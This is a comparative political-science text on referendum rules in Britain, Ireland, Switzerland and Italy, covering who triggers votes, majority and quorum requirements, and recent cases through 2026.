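Britain had no mandatory referendums before 2011, according to International IDEA's *Legal provisions for mandatory referendums at national level*. The Conservative Party had promised in its election manifesto a "referendum lock" on any further transfer of power to the European Union. The coalition it formed with the Liberal Democrats turned the promise into the *European Union Act 2011*.

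The Act was meant to list in advance every kind of change that should need a vote. Section 4 listed thirteen, including giving the EU a new competence (an area in which it may act) or extending an old one, letting an EU body impose new obligations or sanctions on Britain, and giving up a British veto in certain fields. Section 6 added particular decisions, such as adopting the euro, joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office and removing British border controls.

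When governments agreed a treaty amending the EU's founding treaties, a British minister had two months to tell Parliament whether the treaty fell within section 4, and why. Parliament then had to pass an Act approving the treaty and either providing for a referendum, including its question and date, or stating that the treaty did not fall within section 4.

Ministers could also avoid a vote by judging a change insignificant, but this exception was narrow. It applied only when the EU used a simplified procedure for amending parts of one treaty, and only to new powers to impose obligations or sanctions. Parliament had to agree, in an Act, that the effect was not significant. According to the government's explanatory notes to the 2011 Act, a member of the public could challenge the minister's judgement in court.

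Yowell (2012), in *EU Act 2011*, thought the wording broad enough to cover almost any extension of EU competence that applied to Britain. He suggested that the referendum lock might already have changed British policy. At a summit in December 2011, EU leaders wanted to amend the treaties to tighten control of national budgets. Those rules would bind only the euro countries, so would not have required a British vote. But France and Germany also wanted common rules on financial regulation and taxes, and signing could have started a process that gave the EU more power over British finance. Prime Minister David Cameron asked for safeguards, did not get them, and refused to agree to the treaty changes. Yowell speculated that he did so partly to avoid a referendum he might well have lost. The papers on Britain's position were not public, and *The Economist* had a simpler explanation, that Cameron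 did not want to have to persuade his own Eurosceptic MPs to accept closer integration.

If Yowell was right, the lock worked without a vote, much as one would expect from Matsusaka's indirect channel. It is less clear whether it served Britain well. The other countries went ahead through a separate agreement, and members of the House of Lords had warned that the Act would restrict British negotiators. Yowell agreed that it might sometimes suit Britain to accept a treaty that extended EU competence on paper but restrained it in practice.

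The lock gave voters a veto over a list of future decisions drawn up by the government, but it did not cover EU membership, the question many Conservative MPs most wanted to ask. When 81 of them rebelled to demand a referendum on Britain's position in the EU, Foreign Secretary William Hague, who had proposed the lock, relied on the Act in arguing against a vote on leaving.

After Britain voted in 2016 to leave the EU, Oxford Law Blogs' *A New Referendum is a Constitutional Requirement* (2016) and Prospect's *Why a second Brexit referendum is required by law* (2018) argued that the 2011 Act required a second vote, on the terms of departure. This was difficult to argue because section 4 listed additions to the EU's powers and losses of British safeguards, and leaving would return powers to Britain. A deal that let an EU body impose new obligations on Britain might have come closer to fitting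 the list.

Parliament removed the lock before there was a Brexit deal it could apply to. The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 repealed the referendum sections of the European Union Act 2011 with effect from 4 July 2018. In *Always read the small print*, the politician Andrew Adonis, who hoped to use the lock to force a vote on the deal, complained that the repeal sat in a clause on "consequential changes" and that the House of Commons had not debated it. Adonis was writing as a campaigner, and there was an innocent reason for the repeal: a country outside the EU would have no use for the lock, although the repeal took effect while Britain was still a member.

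The lock was an ordinary law, so a later government could repeal it with the same kind of parliamentary majority that had passed it, without asking voters. The Irish requirement has lasted since 1937, and no Irish government can remove it alone.

### Who decides whether a change needs a vote

The Irish constitution has a short rule that every amendment needs a referendum, and judges decide case by case whether a treaty requires an amendment. The British Act instead had a long list of what required a vote, meant to leave little to judgement. Vanuatu falls between the two, requiring a referendum only on changes to the national languages, the electoral system or the parliamentary system. Neither approach prevents disputes. Swiss politicians, for example, disagree over whether new treaties with the EU need a double majority.

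A broad list of changes that require a referendum will include some that few voters care about, so lawmakers add exceptions, which someone then has to apply. The British Act exempted treaty provisions that applied only to other member states, that merely recorded how the EU already used a power, or that admitted a new member. A minister and an opponent could reasonably disagree about whether a provision recorded an existing practice or went beyond it.

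A short rule leaves the same question to the courts, whose emphasis changes. In *Pringle* (2012), the Irish Supreme Court held by six to one that Ireland could join the European Stability Mechanism, a fund for euro countries, without a referendum. The majority read *Crotty* as a case about foreign relations and giving up the powers of government. The dissenting judge feared that this would make *Crotty* meaningless. The Irish Times overstates the rule in saying that all major EU treaties must go to a referendum.

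In *Costello* (2022), a majority of the court found that Ireland could not ratify the EU's trade agreement with Canada unless Parliament first changed certain laws. Cahill's account suggests that the government could therefore change legislation instead of asking voters to amend the constitution. This could be a loophole, like keeping Swiss spending projects just below the sum that requires a vote. But if the new legislation keeps in Ireland the powers that the constitution protects, the requirement has served its purpose without a vote.

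The larger weakness in both countries is that the government proposing a change is the first to judge whether it needs a referendum. FitzGerald's government decided that its treaty did not need one, and under the British Act a minister would have judged first whether a treaty the government had just signed did. A court can correct the government, but only if somebody sues, has standing and gets a hearing before the change becomes irreversible. In 1986, enforcing Ireland's rule depended on one lecturer getting an injunction on Christmas Eve.

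## Switzerland: all three designs in one constitution

The Irish constitution requires a vote on every amendment but gives citizens no way to put a subject on the ballot. The Swiss federal constitution requires the same vote and also lets citizens force a vote on a law that Parliament has passed or on a constitutional change they propose.

### The federal rules

| Instrument | Since | What triggers the vote | Who writes the text | Majority needed |
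|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory referendum | 1848 | Parliament adopts a constitutional amendment | Parliament | Voters and cantons |
| Veto referendum | 1874 | 50,000 voters or eight cantons demand it within 100 days of the law's official publication | Parliament | Voters |
| Popular initiative | 1891 | 100,000 voters sign within 18 months | Citizens | Voters and cantons |

The Swiss usually call the veto referendum "optional", because it takes place only if someone demands it.

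The double majority dates from the founding of the federal state in 1848, a year after a short civil war in which the Protestant cantons defeated an alliance of Catholic ones. Six of the 26 cantons have half a vote each, which makes 23 votes in total, and a proposal needs 12. Zurich, with about 1.6 million people, and Uri, with fewer than 40,000, have one vote each. In November 2020 an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad won 50.7 percent of the popular vote but failed because most cantons rejected it.

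The signature thresholds were once much harder to reach. In 1874 a challenge needed 30,000 signatures, close to 5 percent of an all-male electorate. Switzerland raised the thresholds to their present level in 1977, after women had gained the federal vote, but the population has grown since. Today 50,000 signatures are less than 1 percent of registered voters and 100,000 are less than 2 percent. The French shared initiative requires 10 percent. The deadline is the harder part of a challenge, because organisers need an average of 500 valid signatures a day.

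Neither Parliament nor the Federal Council, the seven-member government, can put a law or a policy question to voters just because it wants their endorsement. If Parliament passes a law and nobody collects signatures, there is no vote. The government can draft a constitutional amendment, which leads to a vote, but both chambers have to pass it first and it then needs the harder majority. The Swiss government therefore can't use a referendum to get around a hostile parliament, as de Gaulle did.

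The authorities keep some control over which initiatives reach a vote and when. Parliament, not a court, decides whether an initiative is valid. It may reject one that mixes unrelated subjects or violates the most basic rules of international law, though it has done so only a handful of times. Federal votes take place on up to four Sundays a year, and the Federal Council chooses which measures go to a vote on each. Parliament has thirty months to deal with an initiative after its organisers hand in the signatures, so organisers who force a vote may wait years for it.

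### How voters have used these rights

Roughly 7 percent of the laws open to challenge since 1874 have faced a vote, and voters have upheld somewhat more than half of those. They have approved about three-quarters of the constitutional amendments that Parliament had to submit to them. By the end of 2025 they had accepted only 26 of the more than two hundred popular initiatives that reached the ballot. Fourteen of those 26 have passed since 2000.

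Recent results vary widely around these averages. In 2024 voters rejected four of the six laws that opponents had challenged, including a motorway expansion and a pension reform. Egger and Magni-Berton count nine popular initiatives in 2024 and 2025. The only one that passed gave pensioners a thirteenth monthly payment each year.

Only about one in nine initiatives succeeds, but organisers can get some of what they want without winning a vote. Parliament can put a counter-proposal on the same ballot, and since 1987 voters have been able to accept both and say which they prefer. It can also pass an ordinary law that meets some of the organisers' demands, and they may then withdraw the initiative, as has happened around a hundred times. The climate campaigners behind the Glacier Initiative, for example, wanted the constitution to commit Switzerland to net-zero emissions by 2050. Parliament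 instead wrote the target into a law, with subsidies for replacing heating systems, and the campaigners withdrew. The right-wing Swiss People's Party, the largest in Parliament, then collected enough signatures to force a referendum on the law, which voters approved in June 2023 with 59.1 percent.

Here citizens triggered the process twice, from opposite sides, and the text that survived was one that Parliament had written under pressure from both.

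### Laws written to survive a challenge

Few laws face a challenge, and the explanation is similar. After 1874 the Catholic conservatives, whom the ruling Radicals had kept out of the federal government since 1848, used the new veto to defeat one Radical law after another. In 1891 the Radicals gave them a seat on the Federal Council. Since 1959 the largest parties have nearly always shared the government, partly because a large party left outside could seriously obstruct it by collecting signatures to force votes on its laws.

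The same reasoning affects individual laws. Before a major bill goes to Parliament, the government sends a draft to the cantons, parties and interest groups for comment, partly to learn who might challenge the bill and what would stop them. During the current negotiations with the European Union (EU), for example, Swiss unions feared that easier access for EU firms would undercut Swiss wages, so unions and employers negotiated protections to accompany the new treaties. The Council of States, the upper house, accepted the compromise by a surprisingly clear margin, according to cash.ch's *Verträge Schweiz-EU*. It also kept a disputed measure that gives employee representatives more protection against dismissal.

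Unions can collect 50,000 signatures, and without their support the treaties would probably fail. But parties, unions and business associations gain most from the threat of a referendum, because they have the members, money and practice to make it credible, which an unorganised group of the same size cannot do. The Swiss system takes the decision whether to hold a vote away from the government and, in practice, gives it largely to organisations.

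Parliament can also limit what a successful Swiss initiative achieves. Citizens cannot initiate ordinary federal laws, so Parliament usually writes the law that puts an initiative into effect, and Swiss courts must apply federal laws even when they conflict with the constitution. Egger and Magni-Berton write that a successful initiative immediately acquires constitutional force and that no other institution may override it. This is right about its legal rank, since only another vote of the people and cantons can change the text.

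In February 2014, 50.3 percent of voters accepted an initiative by the People's Party "against mass immigration". It became Article 121a, which requires Switzerland to control immigration with annual quotas. Quotas would have broken the country's agreement with the EU on free movement of persons, so in 2016 Parliament passed a law without them that only made employers in some occupations notify job centres of vacancies first. The People's Party could have tried to force a vote on that law, but voters could only have rejected it, not strengthened it, and rejection would have left Article 121a with no implementing law.

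Parliament may not have misjudged the voters. In 2020, 61.7 percent of them rejected a People's Party proposal to end free movement itself. The article is still in the constitution, though, and has become important again in the dispute over the new EU treaties.

### The electronic identity law

Swiss voters have decided twice on an electronic identity card for use online and in person. Parliament's first law would have let private companies issue it. Opponents forced a vote, and 64.4 percent of voters rejected the law in March 2021, largely because they did not want companies handling the data.

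The government started again with a free, optional card issued by the state itself. Parliament passed the new law in December 2024 with large majorities in both chambers. Some opponents still feared surveillance, or that businesses would expect the card and so make it compulsory in practice. They collected 55,638 valid signatures, more than the 50,000 needed to force a vote, and on 28 September 2025 voters approved the law with 50.4 percent in favour.

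Almost all of Parliament had supported a law that nearly half the voters opposed, and without the veto referendum nobody would have had to notice this. The government won the vote but still made concessions to the opponents. It had good reason to, since using the card is voluntary and opponents could challenge any later change to the law.

The first vote had the larger effect on policy. Voters could reject the private model but couldn't write its replacement. Because opponents had one main complaint, the government could see more easily than usual why voters had refused, and it changed the feature they disliked most. After Ireland's 2024 vote on care, by contrast, the government had to guess whether voters thought the new text went too far or not far enough.

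### Urgent laws

A veto referendum normally suspends a law until the vote, or until the 100 days have passed without enough signatures. Parliament can put a law into effect at once by declaring it urgent, which requires a majority of all members in each chamber. An urgent law must be temporary, and if opponents collect enough signatures, it lapses a year after its adoption unless voters have approved it by then. An urgent law with no basis in the constitution lapses after a year unless voters and cantons approve it, even if opponents collect no signatures.

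Urgency therefore only delays the vote, but the delay matters. The Covid-19 Act, which Parliament adopted as an urgent law in September 2020, was the legal basis for much of the financial aid to businesses and for some of the government's pandemic powers. By the time voters decided on it in June 2021, many firms depended on the aid, and a No vote would have ended the aid that September. Sixty percent voted Yes. Opponents forced two more votes on later versions of the Act and lost both by similar margins.

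No one can say how many people would have voted differently if the vote had come before the law took effect, though a majority would probably have supported it anyway. Still, when a proposer can put its plan into operation before the vote, voters must choose between keeping the plan and the disruption of ending it, rather than between the plan and the old arrangement.

### Forged signatures

In September 2024 the Swiss press revealed that prosecutors were investigating paid signature collectors on suspicion of forging thousands of signatures. Campaigns had paid commercial firms several francs per signature. Some collectors had apparently copied real people's details without asking, or invented entries. The Federal Chancellery, which oversees federal votes, had reported suspicious cases to prosecutors in 2022, but the public had not known how many there were.

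Local authorities check every signature list, mainly to confirm that each person named is a registered voter in the municipality. This catches invented names, but a forged entry with a real name and the right date of birth can pass unless an official notices the same handwriting throughout a sheet.

The Chancellery said it had no solid evidence that any measure had reached the ballot unlawfully. This is somewhat reassuring, though forgeries good enough to pass the check are also the hardest to count. The campaigns were often victims. Organisers of an initiative for a citizens' service, for example, had paid for signatures that turned out to be false, and were among the first to complain to prosecutors.

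In response, the authorities asked municipalities to report suspicious lists and worked with campaigns and collection firms on common standards. The federal government also began preparing limited trials of electronic collection, in which voters would sign online and a computer would check them against the electoral register. Banning paid collection would be simpler, and the canton of Neuchâtel has done this for its own votes, but a national ban would hurt new groups with few volunteers more than established parties.

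Electronic signing could make forgery much harder. It could also make signatures so easy to collect that many more measures qualify, and Parliament might then want higher thresholds. Swiss politicians who support the trials differ in what they want from them, and the reform will require a decision about how hard it should be to force a vote.

### Which trigger applies to the EU treaties?

Switzerland is not an EU member and deals with the EU through separate treaties. The two sides agreed on a new package at the end of 2024. Graham and Bode (2026), in *Neue Hürde für EU-Abkommen*, call it the most far-reaching change to the relationship in a generation. It covers free movement of persons, electricity, state aid and transport, among other things. Guy Parmelin, who held the rotating Swiss presidency, signed it in Brussels on 2 March 2026, although his party, the People's Party, opposes it.

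The most disputed part is "dynamic" adoption of law, under which Switzerland would update its own rules when EU law changes in the areas covered. A joint arbitration tribunal would settle disputes and, according to Libnanews' *EU–Switzerland* (2026), would have to ask the EU's Court of Justice about any point of EU law it needed to interpret. Swiss voters could still challenge each update, but if they rejected one, the EU could take compensatory measures.

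AWP's *Wirtschaftskomitee startet Kampagne für EU-Vertragspaket* describes a popular vote on the EU treaty package as certain. Opponents can easily find 50,000 signatures, so the government cannot expect to ratify the treaties without a vote. The argument is about which trigger applies, because the trigger determines which majority is needed. A veto referendum needs only a majority of voters, while a mandatory one on this package would also need a majority of cantons.

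The Federal Council wants the veto referendum for the package, and a literal reading of the constitution supports its position. The constitution requires a vote on a treaty that would take Switzerland into a supranational community or an organisation for collective security, and the package would do neither. In 2012 voters also rejected, by about three to one, an initiative that would have required votes on many more treaties.

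Supporters of a double majority argue that the written list is incomplete. Some lawyers believe an unwritten rule requires a mandatory referendum "sui generis" (of its own kind) on any treaty as important as a constitutional amendment. They point to 1992, when the government and Parliament put membership of the European Economic Area to voters and cantons, and both rejected it. In its response to the government's consultation, the People's Party (SVP, 2025) opposed the package but asked for a mandatory referendum as a fallback. It argued that the package would create new institutions, give a role to the EU court and restrict the cantons. It also argued that the package would in substance change at least two articles of the constitution, Article 121a on immigration and Article 96 on competition.

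Somebody has to decide when an unwritten rule applies. In Ireland a court would decide, and in Switzerland Parliament does. A majority in Parliament could look at the polls and then declare almost any treaty important enough to require a referendum, or decline to. This is the closest the Swiss system comes to letting politicians call a referendum at their own discretion, although they would be doing so to make a government plan harder to pass.

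The legal scholar Stefan Schmid warned that parts of the package, such as the EU's directive on citizens' rights, could conflict with Article 121a. According to the news site bluewin, he proposed a temporary constitutional article that expressly approves the treaties. It would override Article 121a because it is the later rule, and it would automatically need the approval of both the people and the cantons because it amends the constitution. This is a clearer argument for such a vote than the unwritten rule, since everyone accepts that constitutional amendments require one. It also addresses a problem that the 2014 initiative created and Parliament never fully resolved.

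But a minority on the political institutions committee of the National Council, the lower house, warned that if Parliament amends the constitution, voters can no longer decide on the treaties and the accompanying laws as one package. That could undo compromises such as the one on wages, because the unions agreed to the treaties on the understanding that the protections would come with them. Keystone-SDA's *Parliament backs controversial plan* (2026) also reports that critics asked why people who think an unwritten rule already requires a double majority want to amend the constitution to get one.

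### Parliament argues over the majority

The committees and chambers have disagreed throughout 2026. In May the National Council's political institutions committee backed the constitutional article by 15 votes to 10. It also asked, by 16 to 9, for a closer look at the unwritten rule, which most of its members found simpler. In June, bluewin reported, the Council of States argued for an hour and a half over which of its committees should lead on the question before deciding by 24 to 20.

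On 30 September the Council of States voted for a double majority. The government's proposal for a simple majority failed by 23 votes to 17, with three abstentions. The chamber then wrote a mandatory treaty referendum into the bill and separately approved a constitutional amendment, so the National Council has to consider both alternatives.

Its committees gave it conflicting advice. On 16 November the political institutions committee announced that it had voted 14–11 for a mandatory referendum. Two days later the foreign-affairs committee, which leads on the package, announced a 15–10 vote for an optional one. It also voted 16–8, with one abstention, against putting the treaties in the constitution, according to Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026).

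The question was still open at the start of December, after the winter session had begun on 30 November. Moneycab's *Schweizer stehen neuen Abkommen mit der EU eher positiv gegenüber* says the National Council's debate will begin on 7 December, with six days set aside over two weeks. If the chambers cannot agree after three rounds, a conciliation conference with thirteen members from each will propose a solution. HeadTopics' *Schweizer Politik*, a summary of Swissinfo's reporting, calls it hardly satisfactory that so few people might decide such a question, though both chambers would still have to accept their proposal.

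The choice could well decide the result. *Cantonal majority* (Rigendinger, 2026) says the requirement could defeat the deal. Small rural cantons tend to be more conservative and more protective of Swiss sovereignty. HeadTopics cites analyses estimating that the requirement adds five to seven percentage points to the share needed, which would mean the treaties need about 55 to 57 percent of the national vote.

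The poll that Moneycab reports puts them close to that line. In October 2026, 41 percent of German-speaking respondents favoured the package and 31 percent opposed it, compared with 39 and 24 percent in French-speaking Switzerland. Among those who had decided, support was about 57 percent for German speakers and 62 percent for French speakers. These figures suggest that the package would probably win a simple majority comfortably but might not win a double majority. However, more than a quarter of respondents were undecided, and the poll left out Italian-speaking Ticino, which has often voted against closer ties with the EU.

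Both camps know this, and the legal dispute is hard to understand without it. Opponents of the treaties mostly find the cantons' consent constitutionally essential, while supporters mostly find it unnecessary. This doesn't make either legal argument wrong, but it does suggest that it is better to settle who must consent to a treaty before anyone knows which treaty it will be.

### The Compass Initiative

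Citizens have tried to settle it themselves with the Compass Initiative, whose full title translates as "For a directly democratic and competitive Switzerland – no passive EU membership". The initiative came from a group around the founders of Partners Group, a Swiss investment firm, and would require a double majority for every treaty that commits Switzerland to adopting foreign law. In August 2026 Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament can decide on the Compass Initiative* (2026) reported that Parliament would review it. Parliament could respond with a counter-proposal covering only the new EU treaties.

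Swiss citizens can use one kind of referendum to change the rules for calling another without the agreement of the government or Parliament, provided that a majority of voters and a majority of cantons approve. Opponents of a French president who stretched Article 11 had no comparable remedy, and neither did voters who wanted to keep Britain's referendum lock.

But they cannot choose the order of the votes. A motion to put the Compass Initiative to voters before the EU package failed, according to a timetable that the People's Party branch in the canton of Zug (SVP Zug) drew up for its members. The timetable, marked as unconfirmed, shows Parliament finishing with the package in June 2027 and possible voting dates in March and June 2028, after the federal elections of October 2027. If the treaties are put to voters first and need only a simple majority, the initiative's backers could win their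 rule after the vote they most wanted it to cover.

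## Italy: citizens can force a vote, and opponents can stay home

Italians can challenge a law of almost any age, while Swiss citizens have 100 days to challenge a new one. Under Article 75 in the Senato della Repubblica's *Constitution of the Italian Republic* (2023), 500,000 voters or five regional councils can force a referendum on repealing all or part of a law. The article excludes laws on taxes, the budget, amnesties and pardons, and laws authorising the ratification of treaties. Repeal succeeds only if a majority of everyone entitled to vote takes part and a majority of the valid votes are Yes (for repeal).

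The threshold of 500,000 signatures is low, at slightly less than 1 percent of the 51.4 million people who could vote in March 2026 (Ministero dell'Interno, 2026). Regional councils can also force a vote, as they did in 2016 on offshore oil and gas drilling. Parties in opposition nationally usually control some of the twenty councils.

The constitution took effect in 1948, but nobody could use this right until May 1970, when Parliament passed the law setting out the procedure. The Christian Democrats, who led every government in between, had little reason to give their opponents a way to repeal laws. They changed their minds when Parliament was about to legalise divorce, because Catholic campaigners wanted a way to reverse it. The campaigners forced a vote in May 1974. Nearly 88 percent of voters took part, and about 59 percent of them chose to keep divorce.

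### What can stop a petition

An office at the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, checks the signatures and whether the petition follows the law. The Constitutional Court then decides whether the question is admissible. The president of the republic, Parliament and the highest courts each choose five of its fifteen judges, who serve a single nine-year term. The government can send the judges its arguments but has no vote. This arrangement is better for petitioners than Switzerland's, where Parliament does the review.

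The Constitutional Court has gone well beyond the list in Article 75. In 1978 it held that a question must also be clear and deal with a single matter, and that voters cannot repeal a law whose content the constitution requires. On these grounds and others it rejected four of the eight petitions before it that year. The extra conditions are sensible but hard to predict, and organisers find out whether they have met them only after collecting all 500,000 signatures. In February 2022 the court rejected a petition on cannabis and another, with more than a million signatures, to legalise some forms of euthanasia. In January 2025 it rejected a petition, also with more than a million signatures, against a law giving the regions more autonomy.

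The Senato della Repubblica's *DDL S. 1544* (2025), a bill by four opposition senators, would have the court review a question earlier, once organisers have 100,000 signatures. If the court approved the question, organisers would have two more months to collect the rest. The senators argue that this would avoid wasted effort and let the judges decide without seeming to defy a large part of the public. The change would place little burden on petitioners. By March 2026, the Senate committee had not started examining the bill.

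Parliament can also prevent a vote by changing the law first, as it did with two of the four petitions that survived in 1978. One concerned the old law on mental asylums. A month before the vote, Parliament replaced it with the Basaglia law, which began closing the asylums. As with many Swiss initiatives, the petition led to a reform without a referendum.

This power would be easy to abuse by passing a nearly identical law. The Constitutional Court addressed this in 1978 too, ruling that if the new law keeps the principles or essential content of the old one, the referendum goes ahead on the new law. The ruling mattered in 2011, when Silvio Berlusconi's government faced a vote on its nuclear power plans soon after the Fukushima accident. The government changed the law to suspend the plans, and Berlusconi said openly that he wanted to avoid a vote that might rule out nuclear power for years.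 The Court of Cassation transferred the question to the new text, and about 94 percent of voters chose repeal.

The rule does not cover what Parliament does later. In 2017 a trade union forced a vote on the vouchers employers used to pay for casual work. The government abolished the vouchers in March, which cancelled the vote planned for May. In June Parliament created a new scheme for casual work that the union considered much the same.

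An early election also delays a repeal referendum, because the procedure stops when the president dissolves Parliament and resumes a year after the election. Opponents of divorce handed in their signatures in 1971, but an early election in 1972 helped push their vote back to 1974.

### Making a new rule by deleting words

Voters in a repeal referendum can only take words out of a law. But if the organisers choose the words carefully, the remaining text can be a rule that Parliament never passed.

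The best-known example is the vote of April 1993 on elections to the Senate. The law divided the country into single-member districts, but a candidate needed at least 65 percent of the vote to win one outright. Hardly anyone did, so parties received nearly all the seats in proportion to their votes. The referendum was on deleting the 65 percent condition, among other words, so that the candidate with the most votes would win the district. There were more seats than districts, and parties would still share the rest proportionally. A few deletions turned a proportional system into one in which first-past-the-post contests filled about three-quarters of the seats.

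About 77 percent of voters took part, and almost 83 percent of them voted Yes. The established parties were collapsing in a corruption scandal, and many voters welcomed the chance to punish them. In August 1993 Parliament passed new electoral laws for both houses, with roughly the same division between district and proportional seats.

A June 2025 referendum used the same technique. Under Italian law, most foreigners from outside the EU must live in the country for ten years before applying for citizenship, but adults adopted by an Italian need only five. Campaigners proposed deleting the words about adoption and the separate ten-year rule, which would have applied the five-year rule to both groups.

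Deleting words gives organisers some power to propose, which a simple veto in the agenda-setter model does not. But they can propose only texts that can be made by deleting words from an existing law, and an admissibility review can rule out the more inventive ones. The Constitutional Court rejected an earlier version of the Senate question in 1991. In 2020 it rejected a petition by eight regional councils that would have made the whole electoral system first-past-the-post, because the question manipulated the text too much.

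A successful repeal also does not stop Parliament from legislating again. On the same day in 1993, about 90 percent of voters chose to abolish state funding of political parties. By December Parliament had introduced generous "reimbursements" of the parties' election expenses.

### Winning by staying home

Suppose a country has 100 registered voters, of whom 35 want to repeal a law, 25 want to keep it and 40 do not care enough to vote. If the first two groups vote, turnout is 60 percent and repeal wins by 35 to 25. If the 25 opponents stay home, turnout is 35 percent and the result is void. The law survives even though more people wanted to repeal it than to keep it.

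The tactic works even if some opponents vote. If 15 of them do, turnout is exactly 50 percent, which is still not a majority, and the tactic fails only if a sixteenth votes. Opponents who are sure of losing a normal vote therefore do better to abstain, unless supporters of repeal make up more than half the electorate. If every opponent abstains, the 50 percent turnout quorum works as a 50 percent approval quorum, which is higher than Denmark's 40 percent. Slovenia avoids this problem with a rejection quorum.

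Abstention also weakens the secret ballot, especially in small towns. When one side stays home, anyone seen at a polling station more or less reveals how they are voting.

Italian politicians of almost every kind have used the tactic. It failed for Bettino Craxi, the Socialist leader, who suggested in 1991 that people go to the beach instead of voting on an electoral reform. More than 62 percent voted, and nearly all of them approved the reform. In 2005 Cardinal Camillo Ruini, then head of the Italian bishops' conference, urged Catholics to stay away from a vote on assisted reproduction, and turnout was about 26 percent. Matteo Renzi, a centre-left prime minister, encouraged people to abstain from the 2016 vote on offshore drilling, and turnout was 31 percent.

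The tactic became more powerful as turnout in general elections fell from about 83 percent in 1996 to about 64 percent in 2022. If 64 percent would normally vote, opponents of repeal need to keep only about 14 percent of the electorate at home. The quorum is also based on an electorate that includes Italians living abroad, who are about 5.5 million of the 51.4 million eligible voters and vote at lower rates.

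Italy often puts several questions to voters on one day, so voting days and questions have to be counted separately. The official results since 1974 show that the two are mixed in the claim, sometimes made, that eight of nine repeal votes met the quorum up to 1995 and only four of 34 have since. The first figure counts voting days and the second counts questions. The second figure also stops before 2025.

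| Period | Voting days that met the quorum | Questions that met the quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 8 of 9 | 35 of 38 |
| 1997–2025 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 39 |

The decline appears on either count. The only success since 1995 was the vote of June 2011, when turnout was about 55 percent on all four questions, including the one on nuclear power. The closest failure came in 1999, when turnout was 49.6 percent on a proposal to abolish the remaining proportional seats in the lower house. More than 90 percent of those who took part voted Yes, but the result was void. Because voters had not formally rejected the proposal, campaigners could bring it back the next year, when turnout was about 32 percent.

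In June 2025 Italians voted on five questions. Italy's largest trade union had brought four of them, on dismissals, compensation, temporary contracts and liability for accidents at work. The fifth was on citizenship. The parties of Giorgia Meloni's right-wing government urged people not to vote. Ignazio La Russa, the president of the Senate, said he would campaign for people to stay home. Meloni went to her polling station but declined to take the ballot papers, so she did not count towards turnout. About 30 percent of voters took part, and all five questions failed.

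Nearly nine in ten of those who voted backed the four labour questions, and about 65 percent backed easier citizenship. These figures are a poor measure of public opinion, because most opponents had no reason to take part. Defenders of the quorum can fairly point out that the Yes votes on the labour questions came from only about 26 percent of the electorate. But the coalition that held a majority in Parliament had won the votes of about 28 percent of the electorate in 2022, with about 44 percent of the vote on a turnout of 64 percent.

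Abstention also costs the organisers money. The state refunds them one euro per valid signature, up to 500,000 euros for each petition, but for a repeal referendum it pays this refund only if turnout meets the quorum.

### Constitutional amendments need no quorum

Article 138 sets different rules for constitutional amendments. Each house must pass an amendment twice, at least three months apart, the second time with an absolute majority of its members. If two-thirds of each house's members approve it in the second vote, no referendum can take place. Otherwise a fifth of the members of either house, 500,000 voters or five regional councils have three months to demand one. If nobody does, the amendment becomes law. In a referendum, a simple majority of valid votes decides the result, whatever the turnout.

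The first such vote, in October 2001, was on the powers of the regions. Turnout was 34.1 percent, which would have voided a repeal referendum, but this vote needed no quorum, so the amendment took effect with 64.2 percent voting Yes.

Article 138 mainly protects the opposition, but a governing majority can also request the referendum. In October 2025 Parliament passed, with less than two-thirds support, an amendment to the rules on judges and prosecutors. It would have barred them from switching between the two roles, split the council that oversees them into two councils with members chosen by lot, and created a new court to handle discipline. The government said that judges and prosecutors were too close for trials to be impartial. According to the Hindustan Times' *Italian voters reject PM Meloni's reforms in referendum blow*, critics saw the amendment as an attempt to control judges whom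 ministers had often attacked in public.

Within days of publication, members of Parliament, including supporters of the reform, had filed four requests for a referendum. The Court of Cassation accepted all four on 18 November, which made a vote certain. The government had a say in its date.

In December, although a referendum question had already been approved, fifteen citizens who opposed the reform began collecting 500,000 signatures. They wanted a longer campaign and a clearer question, since the approved one gave only the title of the law. In *Cronaca di un referendum* (Di Florio, 2026), Antonella Di Florio, one of the fifteen, describes citizens as the main driving force behind the 2026 referendum. This overstates their part, because the vote would have taken place without them.

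Governments had always waited for the three months to end before calling a constitutional referendum, so that everyone entitled to request one could do so. Meloni's government called this one on 13 January 2026, more than two weeks before the period ended, and set it for 22 and 23 March. L'Indipendente's *Referendum giustizia, il governo fissa le date* (2026) reported that more than 350,000 people had already signed and claimed that the government was hurrying to take advantage of a lead in the polls.

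The government had a legal argument. Under a 1970 law, once the court approves a request, the government has 60 days to call the referendum, which must be held on a Sunday 50 to 70 days after it is called. If the 60 days ran from 18 November, the latest possible Sunday was 22 March, the date the government chose. If they ran from the end of the three months, as earlier governments had counted them, the vote could have been as late as 7 June. The fifteen asked an administrative court in Rome to overturn the decision and lost.

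On 6 February the Court of Cassation accepted their petition, ruling that citizens can still request a vote after members of Parliament have done so. It also slightly improved the question by listing the seven articles of the constitution that the reform would change. The next day Italy's head of state issued a decree that adopted the new wording but kept the date of the vote (Presidente della Repubblica, 2026). The petition's organisers also gained broadcasting time and a refund.

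The early date did not help the government. By Di Florio's figures, turnout was 58.9 percent and 53.3 percent voted No, so the constitution did not change. Pollsters had expected a high turnout to favour Yes, and she writes that the No campaigners feared they had lost as turnout rose.

Meloni said she would complete her term, which runs into 2027. Renzi resigned after losing a constitutional referendum in 2016, but he had staked his job on the result, whereas Meloni had repeatedly said the vote was not about her. The Los Angeles Times' *Italian voters reject judicial reform in a setback for Premier Giorgia Meloni* (2026) reported that the campaign still became a test of her leadership, and that the defeat exposed divisions in her coalition and encouraged the centre-left. Daniele Albertazzi, a political scientist quoted in the Hindustan Times, saw no risk of the government falling.

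Turnout in March 2026 was almost twice that of June 2025, nine months earlier and under the same government. In 2025 the governing parties could win by keeping their voters at home, but in 2026 they needed those voters at the polls. Similarly, in 2016 Renzi encouraged abstention in the April vote, when turnout was 31 percent, and campaigned hard for his own constitutional reform in December, when it was about 65 percent.

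The quorum does not explain all of this. Constitutional reforms that divide the main parties attract more attention than rules on temporary contracts, and the 2001 vote shows that people may stay away even when there is no quorum. Still, the quorum gives opponents a reason to discourage voting, as the government did in 2025.

### Signing online

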